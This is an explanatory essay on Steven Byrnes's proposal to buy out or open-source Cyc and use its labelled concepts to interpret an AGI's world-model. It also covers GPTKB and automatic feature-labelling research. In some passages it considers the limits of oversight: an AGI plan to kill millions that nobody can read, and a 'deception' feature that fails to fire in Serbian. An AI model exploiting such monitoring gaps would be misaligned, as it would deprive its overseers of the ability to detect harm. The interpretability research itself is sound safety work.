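# Steven Byrnes's Proposal to Buy Out Cyc for AGI Interpretability

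## What is Cyc, and why would an AI's world-model need labels?

In *Let's buy out Cyc, for use in AGI interpretability systems* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested paying Cycorp to open-source Cyc, a very large database of common-sense knowledge that the company's staff had typed in by hand. He hoped researchers could use its labelled concepts to understand what goes on inside a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any mental task people can. Byrnes, who mostly studies how to make AGI safe if it learns and decides roughly as the human brain does, offered the idea as a brainstorm by a non-expert. In January 2026 he added a note calling the post "terribly outdated in several respects".

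The idea combines two kinds of AI that otherwise have little to do with each other. Every concept in Cyc has a name because people write it down, while the concepts a machine-learning system learns from data have no names.

### How Cyc stores what everybody knows

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist then at Stanford University, started Cyc in 1984. He and his colleagues had worked on expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow subject. These programs did well on the cases their builders had foreseen but badly on everything else. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) blamed this brittleness on a lack of general knowledge, including facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows them, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. They proposed to spend the next decade building a database of this knowledge.

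Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, thought it circular to have a computer learn common sense from text by itself, because it would need common sense to understand the text. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same both times, so a program can only get the right answer if it already has some idea of what police and demonstrators are like. Lenat's solution was to write about a million axioms by hand and then, from the mid-1990s, to have the software use them to help gather the rest.

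Cycorp's staff look for this knowledge in what writers leave unsaid. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers take "its" to mean the horse's, but if "head" were replaced with "roof", they would take it to mean the barn's. So a Cyc author writes down that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but not heads, then makes each statement as general as possible while keeping it normally true. For example, "horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads".

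The author then writes the result in CycL, Cyc's own language, which is an extended form of mathematical logic. Each fact or rule in it is an assertion. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, show some assertions about the day in 1520 when Martin Luther burned a papal decree:

```
(isa BurningOfPapalBull SocialGathering)
(eventOccursAt BurningOfPapalBull CityOfWittenburgGermany)
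```

The first term in each bracket names a relation, and the other terms are the things it relates. The examples mean that the burning of the papal bull was a social gathering and that it took place in Wittenberg. Another relation, `genls`, places a class inside a wider one, so `(genls CombustionReaction ChemicalReaction)` means every combustion reaction is a chemical reaction.

These links save a lot of data entry. Cyc already recorded that social gatherings are events and have attendees, so the software could apply both facts to Luther's bonfire without anyone entering them again. Cyc also limits what each relation can connect. The relation `biologicalMother` takes an animal first and a female animal second, so the software rejects the CycL version of "Julia gave birth to a prime number" even though the sentence is grammatical.

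Other assertions are rules with variables. One such rule is that people love their children, meaning that for any x and y, x loves y if x is a person and y is x's child. Lenat and Marcus combine half a dozen rules of this kind to conclude that a person watching a daughter take her first step is smiling, and a reader can check each inference. Cyc's assertions can express more than an ordinary knowledge graph, which is a database of concepts (nodes) joined by labelled relations (edges). A knowledge graph does not easily represent variables, beliefs about beliefs, or relations among three things, such as one city lying between two others.

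For Byrnes's purpose, Cyc's names matter more than its logic, and its developers were unusually strict about names. The English word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure. Lenat pointed out that a reader needs to know the sizes of boxes and pens to tell which meaning applies in "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box". Cyc represents the two meanings as separate concepts with separate assertions, and their shared spelling as a fact about English.

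Cyc can split meanings much more finely than a dictionary does. In 1985, Lenat and colleagues considered the statement that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings, and found six things it could mean. For example, the wings might be short in absolute terms, shorter than expected for a water bird, or short compared with the grebe's other body parts. The article they were encoding meant that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than other water birds' wings are. The team gave each of the six meanings its own relation. Byrnes understood from an interview with Lenat that a word with dozens of definitions would become dozens of Cyc tokens. He added that he might be wrong, but the grebe example suggests he had the right idea.

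A collection of everyday truths soon runs into contradictions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in total darkness. In classical logic, a contradiction is disastrous because any statement follows from it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat* episode (2021), Lenat said his team took about five years to accept that the database as a whole could not be consistent.

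Their solution was to divide it into microtheories. *The Cyc Knowledge Base*, a description of the system, calls a microtheory "essentially a bundle of assertions". The assertions share background assumptions, such as that there is enough light, that the year is 2023, or that the setting is a cartoon in which the coyote comes back to life in the next scene. Assertions within a microtheory should be consistent with each other, but they may contradict assertions in other microtheories. The software can therefore name several Jedi when a question concerns *Star Wars* and answer that there are none when it concerns the real world. To use an assertion from one microtheory in another, it has to include any assumption that the two do not share. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

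Even within a microtheory, nearly every assertion is true only by default. For example, animals have one head, but some calves are born with two. Authors can enter exceptions to an assertion, and exceptions to those exceptions. When there are arguments both for and against a conclusion, the software collects them and chooses between them using rules such as preferring the more specific argument.

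### What it cost, and why few expected AGI from it

Before starting Cyc, Lenat asked about half a dozen eminent colleagues, including the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Allen Newell, how many pieces of knowledge it would need. One calculated how many things a ten-year-old could have committed to long-term memory, and another multiplied the number of words a fluent speaker knows by the number of facts needed for each. Despite their different methods, they all arrived at a number near a million. Lenat said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the estimates were too low by a factor of ten or more.

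The published figures grew accordingly. In 1995 Lenat reported about a million hand-written axioms, some 100,000 concepts and 100 person-years of work. In 2006 Matuszek and colleagues counted more than 2.2 million assertions about more than 250,000 terms, after roughly 900 person-years. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus gave "tens of millions" of assertions and 2,000 person-years. The most exact late figures come from an outsider, Yuxi Liu, who published *Cyc*, a history of the project, on the blog *Yuxi on the Wired* in 2025. Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or a little under $7 and about eight minutes of work per rule.

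These counts may not all measure the same thing. Taken at face value, they imply that Cyc's authors added assertions about ten times as fast after 2006 as before. Better tools explain some of that, since Cycorp wrote software that helped its authors generalise a new assertion and warned them when it conflicted with an old one. But Lenat himself called the exact number a red herring, with good reason, because a bigger count can mean more knowledge or just the same knowledge spread across more rules. For example, Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. Recording that surgeons are rarely masons, that doctors are rarely plumbers, and so on for every pair would take another million rules, but a single general rule about occupations can replace them all.

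The payoff Lenat predicted did not come. The software was supposed to start collecting knowledge in bulk in the mid-1990s, but in 2023 Cycorp's staff were still checking every axiom by hand before adding it. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had ever shown general intelligence. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram (2023) praised Cyc as "a magnificent experiment", but thought its main lesson was that capturing the world needs frameworks beyond logic.

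Speed was also a problem, because a logic rich enough to express whatever people say in English makes general-purpose reasoning too slow to be practical. In a footnote to his paper with Marcus, Lenat admitted that Cyc's general theorem prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team had switched it off about ten years earlier. Cyc relied instead on some 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one type of problem. Lenat and Marcus called it "understandable" that almost all AI researchers had moved to neural networks, which learn from examples, because the logic was slow and Cyc's approach required writing tens of millions of rules.

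Byrnes shared the majority view, citing and agreeing with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's dismissal of Cyc as a path to AGI. He also wondered whether Cyc was even meant to be one. These doubts don't count against his proposal, which would use Cyc for its vocabulary and facts and leave the thinking to another system.

### A world-model without names

A world-model is the store of learned concepts and connections that a mind or an AI uses to predict the world. A person's world-model lets them expect coffee to fall out of an upturned cup. An AI that learns from data has to build its own world-model, and the contents have no labels because of how the AI builds it.

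A system that learns to predict what comes next in videos of traffic starts with many adjustable numbers that have no particular meaning. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction more accurate. If cars with a certain make of tyre tend to have a certain kind of hubcap, a system that has learned the pattern predicts a little better than one that hasn't, so training will tend to strengthen whatever internal connection captures it. Nobody labels any part of that connection "tyre". If the training data also includes text, the system learns to predict the word, but nothing in the procedure attaches the word to the particular numbers that represent the concept.

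Cyc has labels because the people who built it needed names for their concepts. The software doesn't need them. If someone replaced `SocialGathering` with a serial number everywhere in the database, the inference engine would reach the same conclusions, but people reading them wouldn't know what the number meant.

Lenat had run into this problem with AM, an earlier program he built in the 1970s to search for interesting mathematical ideas. AM gave its discoveries machine-generated names like "concept-421". According to Liu, Lenat checked the program regularly, and when he recognised a concept, such as the prime numbers, he renamed it. This was manageable because AM had a few hundred concepts and its designer was there to name them.

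Byrnes described the same problem at the scale of an AGI in 2026, in a discussion under his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He asked readers to imagine a world-model with 10 million nodes and a billion connections. It is something like a Bayes net, a network whose nodes stand for things that may be true and whose connections record how strongly one makes another likely. One of the connections is "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with strength 0.16209". This means roughly that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody could tell that by looking at the network. A plan in such an AI's mind would be a list of a few thousand more numbers. Byrnes asked how anyone would work out from that list whether the plan was going to kill 200 million people.

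Interpretability research tries to answer such questions by examining what a trained AI system represents and computes internally. In Byrnes's example, labeling 10 million nodes at one minute each would take about 80 person-years, and a minute is surely too little time to work out what an unknown node stands for. The example also makes the task easier by giving each concept its own node. In real neural networks, a concept is often spread over many units, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

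The labels would not stay correct either. Byrnes estimates that a person consults and edits their world-model perhaps five times a second. At that speed, an AI would make about 18,000 edits an hour. He expects that a company that paused its AI to update the labels after every batch of edits would lose out to a competitor that ran its AI at full speed.

The commenter he was arguing with was more hopeful, because a world-model kept separate from the part of the AI that makes decisions should be easier to study than the two tangled together. One could then simulate a plan in the world-model and discard it if large numbers of people die. Byrnes asked how this would be done, since the simulation also runs on unlabelled nodes. He has a point, though the commenter's scheme may need fewer labels than the example suggests. Screening plans for mass death would not require labels for hubcaps, but it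 would require knowing which of the 10 million nodes mean "person" and "dies", and being sure they were the right ones.

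## What did Byrnes propose, and how would it work?

Byrnes opened the 2021 post by saying he had heard that people should be brainstorming ways to spend "massive amounts of money" on AGI safety. Donors seemed to have more money for the field than they could find uses for. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, another post on the problem, said that there were few research groups, that they could supervise only a limited number of newcomers, and that funders struggled to tell good applicants from bad ones. Organisations could spend money faster on goods and services than on new hires, though researchers gave better value. Buying an existing database is one such purchase, since nobody has to train or vet a research team first.

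Byrnes hedged the idea heavily. He apologised in case it was stupid, said he was not an interpretability researcher, and had not asked Cycorp for a price (his wild guess was eight figures). His first answer to why it might help was "Well maybe it won't." Most of what he knew about Cyc came from an interview with Lenat and a few web pages. It was very probably the September 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had heard, since the post reuses Lenat's example of an upside-down coffee cup.

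Byrnes only wanted Cycorp to open-source Cyc, although his title refers to a buyout. The existing owners could do this without selling the company, with its staff and customers, to a new owner. Researchers already had some access to Cyc. Lenat said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Cycorp usually offered the whole knowledge base to people who approached it about collaborating on research. An open licence would let anyone build on the knowledge base without negotiating with the company.

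Cycorp had also released a free subset called OpenCyc, but it left out the rules of thumb that Byrnes's proposal depends on. Lenat explained that OpenCyc covered how terms such as "person", "night" and "bed" relate to each other, but not that people sleep at night, lying down, with their eyes closed.

The post is about AGI in general. Byrnes referred simply to a trained model, and only later made the idea part of his work on brain-like AGI.

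### An interface with two sides

Byrnes pictured a future interpretability system as an interface between things people can read and the unlabelled contents of an AI's world-model. Cyc would supply the readable side. A researcher could follow a link from part of the world-model to a Cyc concept to learn what that part represents, or start from the Cyc concept for "person" and find where the model represents people. Byrnes described the interface again in *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, his 2022 entry for the Future Fund, a foundation that was collecting project ideas.

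The 2021 post does not explain how to make those links. In 2022 Byrnes suggested a separate project to build a tool that would match some entries in a readable world-model with some internal variables of a language model such as GPT-3. He thought the match might be "fuzzy, many-to-many", with one concept corresponding to several parts of the language model and one part to several concepts.

A linear probe, which looks for a pattern of activity common to known examples of a concept, could provide a first guess. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains the method with an imaginary AI that has three neurons. The researcher gives the AI various inputs about cats and averages each neuron's activity across them, getting, for example, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These averages define a direction in three-dimensional space, and the researcher takes that direction to represent cats.

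Such a guess can easily be wrong. If nearly every picture of a screen door also shows a porch, the probe may find the model's concept of a porch instead. Byrnes wanted to use Cyc's facts to check the links. After linking part of the model to a Cyc concept, researchers would test whether the model "endorses" Cyc's facts about that concept, meaning that it also treats them as true. If it does, the link is probably right, and if it fails in some area, they would find out why.

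### Why not use English?

Byrnes preferred Cyc to English, even though English is also human-readable and is free to use, because Cyc's concepts are less ambiguous than English words and it comes with millions of facts for testing a match.

Lenat illustrated the ambiguity with the word "in". Coffee is in a cup, air is in a room and a person is in a jacket, but these are different relations, and Cyc had about 75 such relations for "in" by 2021. The differences affect what happens when, for example, someone turns the cup over. The coffee falls out, but the sugar dissolved in the coffee stays in it. If a tool labelled part of a model "in", its user wouldn't know which relation the model had learned.

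This argument has limits, because a careful English phrase can pick out a single meaning. Cyc itself uses such phrases. Lenat said most of its roughly one million concepts have names made of three or four English words. Cyc's advantage is that its developers have already separated the meanings and given each one its own facts.

Those facts are hard to collect from ordinary text. Lenat pointed out that a web search finds more mentions of water flowing uphill than downhill, because people use the phrase as a figure of speech for something unlikely. Cyc's developers wrote down the obvious fact that water flows downhill.

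A formal language can also show how concepts combine. For this reason, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests replacing lists of a model's features with more structured objects, such as logical formulas. A list might contain "alarm" and "guard", while a formula could state that the alarm sounds unless the guard is present.

Byrnes thought an English interface would have both strengths and weaknesses compared with Cyc, and suggested having both interfaces. He didn't list the strengths, but two are fairly clear. People need no training to read English, and they can describe something new in it without waiting for a Cyc author to add a concept. Having both would be easier because Cyc has templates that, according to Lenat and Marcus, turn anything in CycL into passable English. Getting software to understand English is much harder.

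### Testing a match for "screen door"

Suppose researchers have found two parts of a model, A and B, that might represent screen doors. They substitute each for "screen door" in Cyc's assertions and measure the probability the model assigns to each result. In the table below, the fact about air comes from Byrnes's post. The other facts and all the numbers are invented.

| Assertion about a screen door | Candidate A | Candidate B |
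|---|---|---|
| Air can pass through it when it is shut | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Flies cannot pass through it when it is shut | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| People can see through it | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| People can walk through the doorway when it is open | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| A pocket knife can cut through it | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | **0.92** | **0.60** |

A is clearly the better match. B does as well as A on three of the five facts but fails on the ones about air and knives, which suggests that B represents glass patio doors.

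The test works here because the list is short and two of its facts separate the candidates. Cyc's full list for screen doors would be much longer, and most of it would come from broader classes such as doors and physical objects. If the researchers added 95 of these general facts and the model gave each one a probability of 0.95 for both candidates, the averages would be 0.95 for A and 0.93 for B, and the wrong match would look almost as good as the right one.

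A better test would give most weight to facts that distinguish a concept from similar ones. Cyc's hierarchy should make many of these facts easy to find, because its developers attached them to a specific concept, such as screen doors, rather than to a broader one, such as doors.

### How the test could mislead

Byrnes wrote only that researchers would check the model's agreement "(somehow)", so any judgement of the test has to be inferred from how Cyc and trained models work.

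Asking the model in English whether air can pass through a screen door would not test the match. The question doesn't involve the link between Cyc's concept and A or B, so the model would output "yes" whichever one the researchers had chosen.

The test has to act on A itself. Researchers might activate A in a model that predicts video, then see whether a curtain behind the closed door moves in the breeze. That works for screen doors because people can watch the result. For a fact such as "a promise creates an obligation", researchers would have to look for the effect in other parts of the model, and they would need to know what those parts represent. They could start with the concepts that are easiest to check and use them to test the others, as people do with a crossword, but an early mistake could make later wrong answers seem to fit.

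A wrong mapping can also pass the test if it preserves all the relations that Cyc records. If Cyc's only assertions about left and right were that they are opposites and that turning one way undoes turning the other, swapping the two concepts would leave both assertions true, so the test would accept the swapped mapping. Adding the fact that the human heart lies slightly left of centre would expose the swap, provided the researchers had matched "heart" correctly.

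More assertions rule out more of these rearrangements. Cyc has tens of millions of assertions about roughly a million concepts, or a few dozen per concept on average. Familiar concepts probably have enough, but obscure ones may not. Facts that the software derives from these assertions, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, would not rule out any more rearrangements, even though Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning could yield tens of billions of new conclusions. Any rearrangement that keeps the original assertions true also keeps true whatever follows from them.

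Near misses are more worrying than exact swaps. A model might have separate concepts for being happy and looking happy. Most rules of thumb about happiness fit both, since happy people usually look happy, but someone faking a smile only looks happy. An overseer reading an AI's plan to make people "happy" would want to know which concept the plan refers to. A single rule about fake smiles could distinguish them, if Cyc contains one and its effect isn't lost when the researchers average over many rules.

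So a pass is weaker evidence than it first appears. Lenat described a similar asymmetry in a medical project with the US National Institutes of Health. Cyc searched for causal chains that might explain why a genetic mutation was associated with a disease. One chain implied that patients with the mutation would have higher levels of active vitamin D in their blood, which researchers could check in the data. Lenat said finding no increase would count strongly against the explanation, while finding one would support it only somewhat.

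A model can fail Byrnes's test without being wrong, because Cyc's assertions are true only by default. A model that has learned about more of the exceptions to a rule may reasonably give that rule a lower probability. The test questions should therefore be about what is normally true.

Tests can also fail because of context. A table is solid to someone putting down a cup, but mostly empty space at the atomic scale. A model could classify either statement as false if the researchers tested it in the wrong context. Cyc handles this better than a plain list of English facts because an assertion's microtheory indicates which context to set up.

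Cyc will sometimes be wrong or out of date. The pattern of failures may help researchers tell an error in Cyc from a bad match. A bad match should fail on several facts about the same concept, as B did, while an isolated mistake in Cyc should cause one failure among many passes. If the context is the problem, the failure should disappear once the researchers supply the right context. None of these signs is completely reliable, since an error in a general rule would affect every concept that inherits it.

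Cyc's developers already investigate in a similar way when a new assertion seems to contradict an old one, but doing this for a whole world-model would take a lot of labour. If the model rejected one in a hundred of 30 million assertions, researchers would have 300,000 failures to investigate. At eight minutes each, about as long as Cyc's developers took to write a rule, the work would take 40,000 hours, or some 20 person-years. An AI that kept learning would have changed its world-model in the meantime.

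The test helps least with concepts that Cyc lacks. An AGI that discovered new physics or invented a new kind of fraud would have ideas that nobody had entered in Cyc. Byrnes allowed for gaps in 2022 when he wrote about matching only a subset of the entries with a subset of the model's variables. A tool that left the unmatched parts blank would show users where they could not read the model, while one that always chose the nearest Cyc concept would hide the gaps by giving new ideas familiar names. Researchers could sometimes describe a new idea by combining existing concepts in CycL, but they would first have to understand the idea, which is what they wanted the labels to help them do.

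## Was Cyc worth buying, or could machines write the labels?

The replies to Byrnes's post were mixed. One reader, who had heard the same podcast, thought Cyc might help AI systems explain their actions in terms people could follow. Another had the impression that nothing really useful had ever come of Cyc and wouldn't pay much for access. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave the most detailed objection. He thought Cyc would cost too much and that language models could already produce much of the same knowledge.

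### What would it have cost?

Byrnes based his eight-figure guess on a search result that put Cycorp's annual revenue at about $5 million. He hadn't checked that figure, and it may have been too high. Owler's *Cycorp* page, a business directory entry from when Lenat still ran the company, estimates revenue at between $100,000 and $5 million.

Gwern multiplied the $5 million by five, which he had read in several articles was typical for small private businesses, and got $25 million. Another commenter asked why he had chosen five when the average price-to-earnings ratio of large American companies was around 30. Multiplying by 30 gave $150 million.

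A further reply pointed out a mistake in that sum. A price-to-earnings ratio applies to profit, and Cycorp's profit was probably negative. The company would be worth $150 million on this basis only if all its revenue were profit. Gwern had used a multiple of revenue, which can be far higher than five for a fast-growing start-up, but Cycorp didn't seem to be growing fast. He thought five was generous for a 26-year-old company "going nowhere fast", and added that a higher multiple would only make the purchase look worse.

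Releasing Cyc openly might have cost less than buying the company. One person replied that many companies profit from software they give away, and the commenter who had arrived at $150 million thought Cycorp might accept far less for an open licence. All of Cycorp's income had come from commercial work since 2016, so the effect of a release depended largely on what its customers were paying for. It would have done little harm if they mostly wanted Cycorp's staff to build systems for them, but if they wanted the knowledge base itself, the owners would have been giving away their main asset.

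Even $25 million is only an eighth of the $200 million Liu estimates Cyc cost to build. Gwern answered that most of what the money bought would be useless or quickly lose its value.

One commenter suggested that researchers could cheaply estimate the value of the whole of Cyc by training a language model further on the parts Cycorp had already released and measuring any improvement. They could also ask Michael Witbrock, who had worked on Cyc and knew about AI alignment.

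The released parts were not a fair sample, though. Even the last version of OpenCyc, from 2012, which had 239,000 concepts and about 2.1 million facts, left out the rules of thumb. ResearchCyc, which Cycorp licensed for free to about 600 research groups, included some of these rules. Cycorp had withdrawn OpenCyc by 2017 and stopped supporting ResearchCyc by the end of 2019, although a copy of OpenCyc is still on GitHub. The test would also have measured how much a model can learn from Cyc, whereas Byrnes wanted to use Cyc to interpret a model.

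### GPT-3 as an author of common sense

Gwern's main evidence was a paper from the same autumn. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to write a knowledge graph about everyday cause and effect. They based it on ATOMIC, a graph written by paid members of the public. Each entry in ATOMIC links an event to something that follows from it, explains it or prevents it. One of the machine-written entries is "X starts running, so X gets in shape".

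They first gave GPT-3 lists of ten events, drawn from a pool of 100 good human-written ones, and had it continue each list. This produced 165,000 different events. A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences for each event under each of seven relations, such as what X needed to do beforehand or how X feels afterwards. After removing duplicates and fragments, they had 6.5 million entries.

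Many were bad. One said that X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. So the team collected human verdicts on 10,000 entries and used them to train a second model, the critic, to recognise bad ones. They could then choose how strictly to filter. Human raters judged samples of each version:

| Knowledge graph | Entries | Raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
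| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, lightly filtered | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, strictly filtered | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

The strictly filtered graph was about four times the size of the human one and more accurate. West and colleagues estimated that generating the full set cost about $6,000, compared with a conservative estimate of $40,000 for the human graph. In 2021, this was strong evidence that people no longer had to type in every fact. But the experiment covered only seven relations, all about people and events. The team left physical common sense to future work, so the experiment didn't cover facts such as air passing through a screen door.

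Byrnes replied that he was happy to have a human-legible world-model from any source, but he was puzzled about how an automatic method would give its concepts clear, unambiguous labels, which he called "the key ingredient". He had assumed that a person would have to write hundreds of thousands of these labels, such as "friend-in-the-Quaker-sense" (Quakers call each other Friends).

The GPT-3 graph doesn't remove this doubt, because its entries are ordinary English phrases. "X starts running" could describe a jogger or a candidate for mayor. A reader can tell from "gets in shape" that X is jogging, but the graph has no separate concept for each meaning.

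Gwern answered with a favourite maxim: "Sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence." If a model fails to produce something, a better prompt may elicit it. He added that training models on their own output had worked for StarCraft, French translation and mathematics, so people should not be surprised if it worked for knowledge graphs. This was a good reason not to assume language models would fail, but not an explanation of how to distinguish two kinds of friend.

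### Telling Munich from *Munich*

The closest thing to an answer is GPTKB, a series of knowledge bases that researchers in Dresden and elsewhere have extracted from OpenAI's models. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, started by asking a model for facts about one person, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, as triples (two things joined by a relation). They then asked about every named thing in the answers, and so on. The first run took 27 hours. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, did this again with a stronger model, and Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, redesigned the process.

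| Version | Source model | Triples | Cost | True | Plausible | Implausible or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | $3,500 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | $14,136 | 75.5% | 5% | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.7% |

The accuracy figures come from language models that compared samples of triples with web pages. The checking methods changed between versions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. For the latest version, people also checked 200 triples and found 94.5% true and 2% false.

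The redesign matters more for Byrnes's question than the accuracy does. Earlier versions identified things by the spelling of their names, so the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's film *Munich* became one entry. In GPTKB 2.0, each thing has its own number, a name and a short description. When "Munich" appears in a triple about an actor's notable works, the program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names and prompts the model to check whether any of them fits. The description of the city doesn't, so the model writes a new one, "A 2005 historical drama thriller film", and the film gets its own entry. Some names are very common (the finished knowledge base has 309 different entries called "Faculty of Law"), so a second check compares the descriptions of entries with exactly the same name.

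This works well. Hu and colleagues checked 100 pairs of entries that shared a name and found that the two entries were different things in every pair. When the program merged mentions with the same name, 2 of 100 merges were wrong, compared with 9 of 100 when the names were different. The version that went by spelling listed 365 members of the eurozone, which has 21. GPTKB 2.0 still lists 30, partly because it confuses countries with their governments.

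The descriptions turn out to matter as much as Byrnes supposed. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), which presents the project's website, reports a test in which the automatic judge rated the same kind of sample without the description of each triple's subject. The share rated true fell from 92.8% to 80%, and the share rated false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%.

But the careful procedure doesn't cover the Quaker example, because it applies only to named things, such as cities, films and people. "Friend" is a class or a relation, and Hu and colleagues use a simpler procedure for those because they found that two classes or relations rarely share a name. Once the knowledge base contains a class with a given name, the program links every later use of that name to it without querying the model again. A Quaker Friend and an ordinary friend would therefore end up as one class unless the model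 happened to name them differently. Since the model can tell two Munichs apart, it could very probably tell two kinds of friend apart if the program queried it. That would take more queries, and nobody in the GPTKB project has yet done it for everyday concepts on this scale.

GPTKB's content also differs from Cyc's. It is full of birthplaces, release dates and postcodes. Its queries to the model cover only named things, so they aren't designed to collect the facts about doors, cups and noses that Cyc's staff spent decades writing down.

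At $25 million for about 30 million rules, Cyc would have cost about 83 cents a rule, while GPTKB 2.0 cost less than 0.02 cents per triple. Cyc's rules are far more general than GPTKB's triples, so the true gap is smaller than this 4,600-fold difference suggests. Still, the price of Cycorp would have covered more than 3,500 runs of the GPTKB procedure, and some of those runs could have focused on common sense.

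A machine-written reference such as GPTKB costs less than Cyc, but it records GPT-5.1's outputs, including its mistakes. If researchers used GPTKB to check their reading of a related model, both GPTKB and the model might contain the same error, and the check would miss it. Cyc contains mistakes too, but because people wrote it, its mistakes are less likely to match the model's.

### Labelling the model itself

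Other researchers use language models to write labels directly for what they find inside a neural network. They usually begin with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first one's activity as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or the names of cities. A language model is given the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, released free software that does this for millions of features, far more than people could label by hand.

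Researchers score a label by how well it predicts the feature's behaviour. In one test, called detection, another language model gets only the label and some sentences, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, it has to judge whether the highlighted words in a sentence are the ones that activate the feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 75% on detection and 76% on fuzzing. Label-based predictions that a feature would be active were right 85% of the time on average, but they missed about a third of the cases in which it was active. The labelling model receives only the strongest examples, so its descriptions tend to leave out the weaker ones.

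Some labels are too vague to help. The label-filtering instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) warn against descriptions such as "things" and "important words". Other labels are wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a human review of 100 cases in which an automatic judge gave a model's description of a feature a score of zero. The reviewers traced 43.5% of the failures to poor labels in the automatically written answer key, and another 11% to the judge.

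A label can also look right but hold only in some conditions. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. He chose features that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a meaning rather than a language or spelling. He then gave the model the same sentence in Serbian. The features failed to respond up to four times as often to the Serbian sentence as to an English rewording, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, though the words were identical. The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because Karne had picked features that already worked in English. Still, an overseer relying on a feature labelled "deception" could miss deception in Serbian.

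Newer methods check explanations more thoroughly. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes several explanations of a feature, then tests and refines them, much as a person would. But even a perfect labeller would find some features with no everyday meaning. In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), a language model sorted 99 appearances of features by the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) most closely tied to each. It classed 76 as coherent, four as mixed and 19 as about the token's form. The model agreed with one of the paper's authors 81.8% of the time.

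Machines can now write labels in bulk, which Byrnes doubted in 2021, but the labels still need the kind of test he wanted Cyc for. Cyc or another knowledge base could supply the facts for that test.

### What Cyc still had in its favour

One commenter thought Cyc had the advantage over every other knowledge graph because it was much bigger and its relations could join any number of things, not just two. But Wikidata, the volunteer-run database behind Wikipedia, has far more assertions, with 1.62 billion against Cyc's tens of millions in Hu and colleagues' 2024 comparison. Cyc may well have been the largest collection of general rules of thumb, which Lenat and Marcus point out make up nearly all of its hand-written assertions, since the software can look up particular facts elsewhere.

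GPTKB 2.0 illustrates the second advantage. A distance involves two cities and a number, but a triple can link only two things, so GPT-5.1 created a relation called `distanceToDresden` to record that Chemnitz is 75 km away. People can read that easily, but every other city would need its own relation, and a program that treats the names as symbols couldn't tell that they all concern distance. The commenter allowed that Cyc's knowledge might be made to fit into an ordinary graph. One way is to make each measurement a node linked to both cities and the number, though this makes the graph more complicated.

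Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that Cyc and language models should work together. Cyc could challenge a model's false statements, draw further conclusions from its true ones, and supply sources and reasoning that people can check. It could also generate millions of obvious truths for models to train on, such as "people believe cats can breathe." These proposals were meant to make a model's output more reliable, not to read its internals.

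Lenat and Marcus's idea about translation is more useful for Byrnes's purpose, because it would let machines add to Cyc. When Cycorp's staff asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, the result looked impressive at first, but it mistakenly represented the date as the thing doing the touching. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might be able to repair such attempts. They also suggested training a language model to translate Cyc's own English versions of its assertions back into CycL, since Cyc could compare each attempt with the original. Cyc could then check whether a new assertion repeats or contradicts something it already holds. Its role would be similar to that of West and colleagues' critic, with the advantage that people could inspect its reasons for rejecting an entry.

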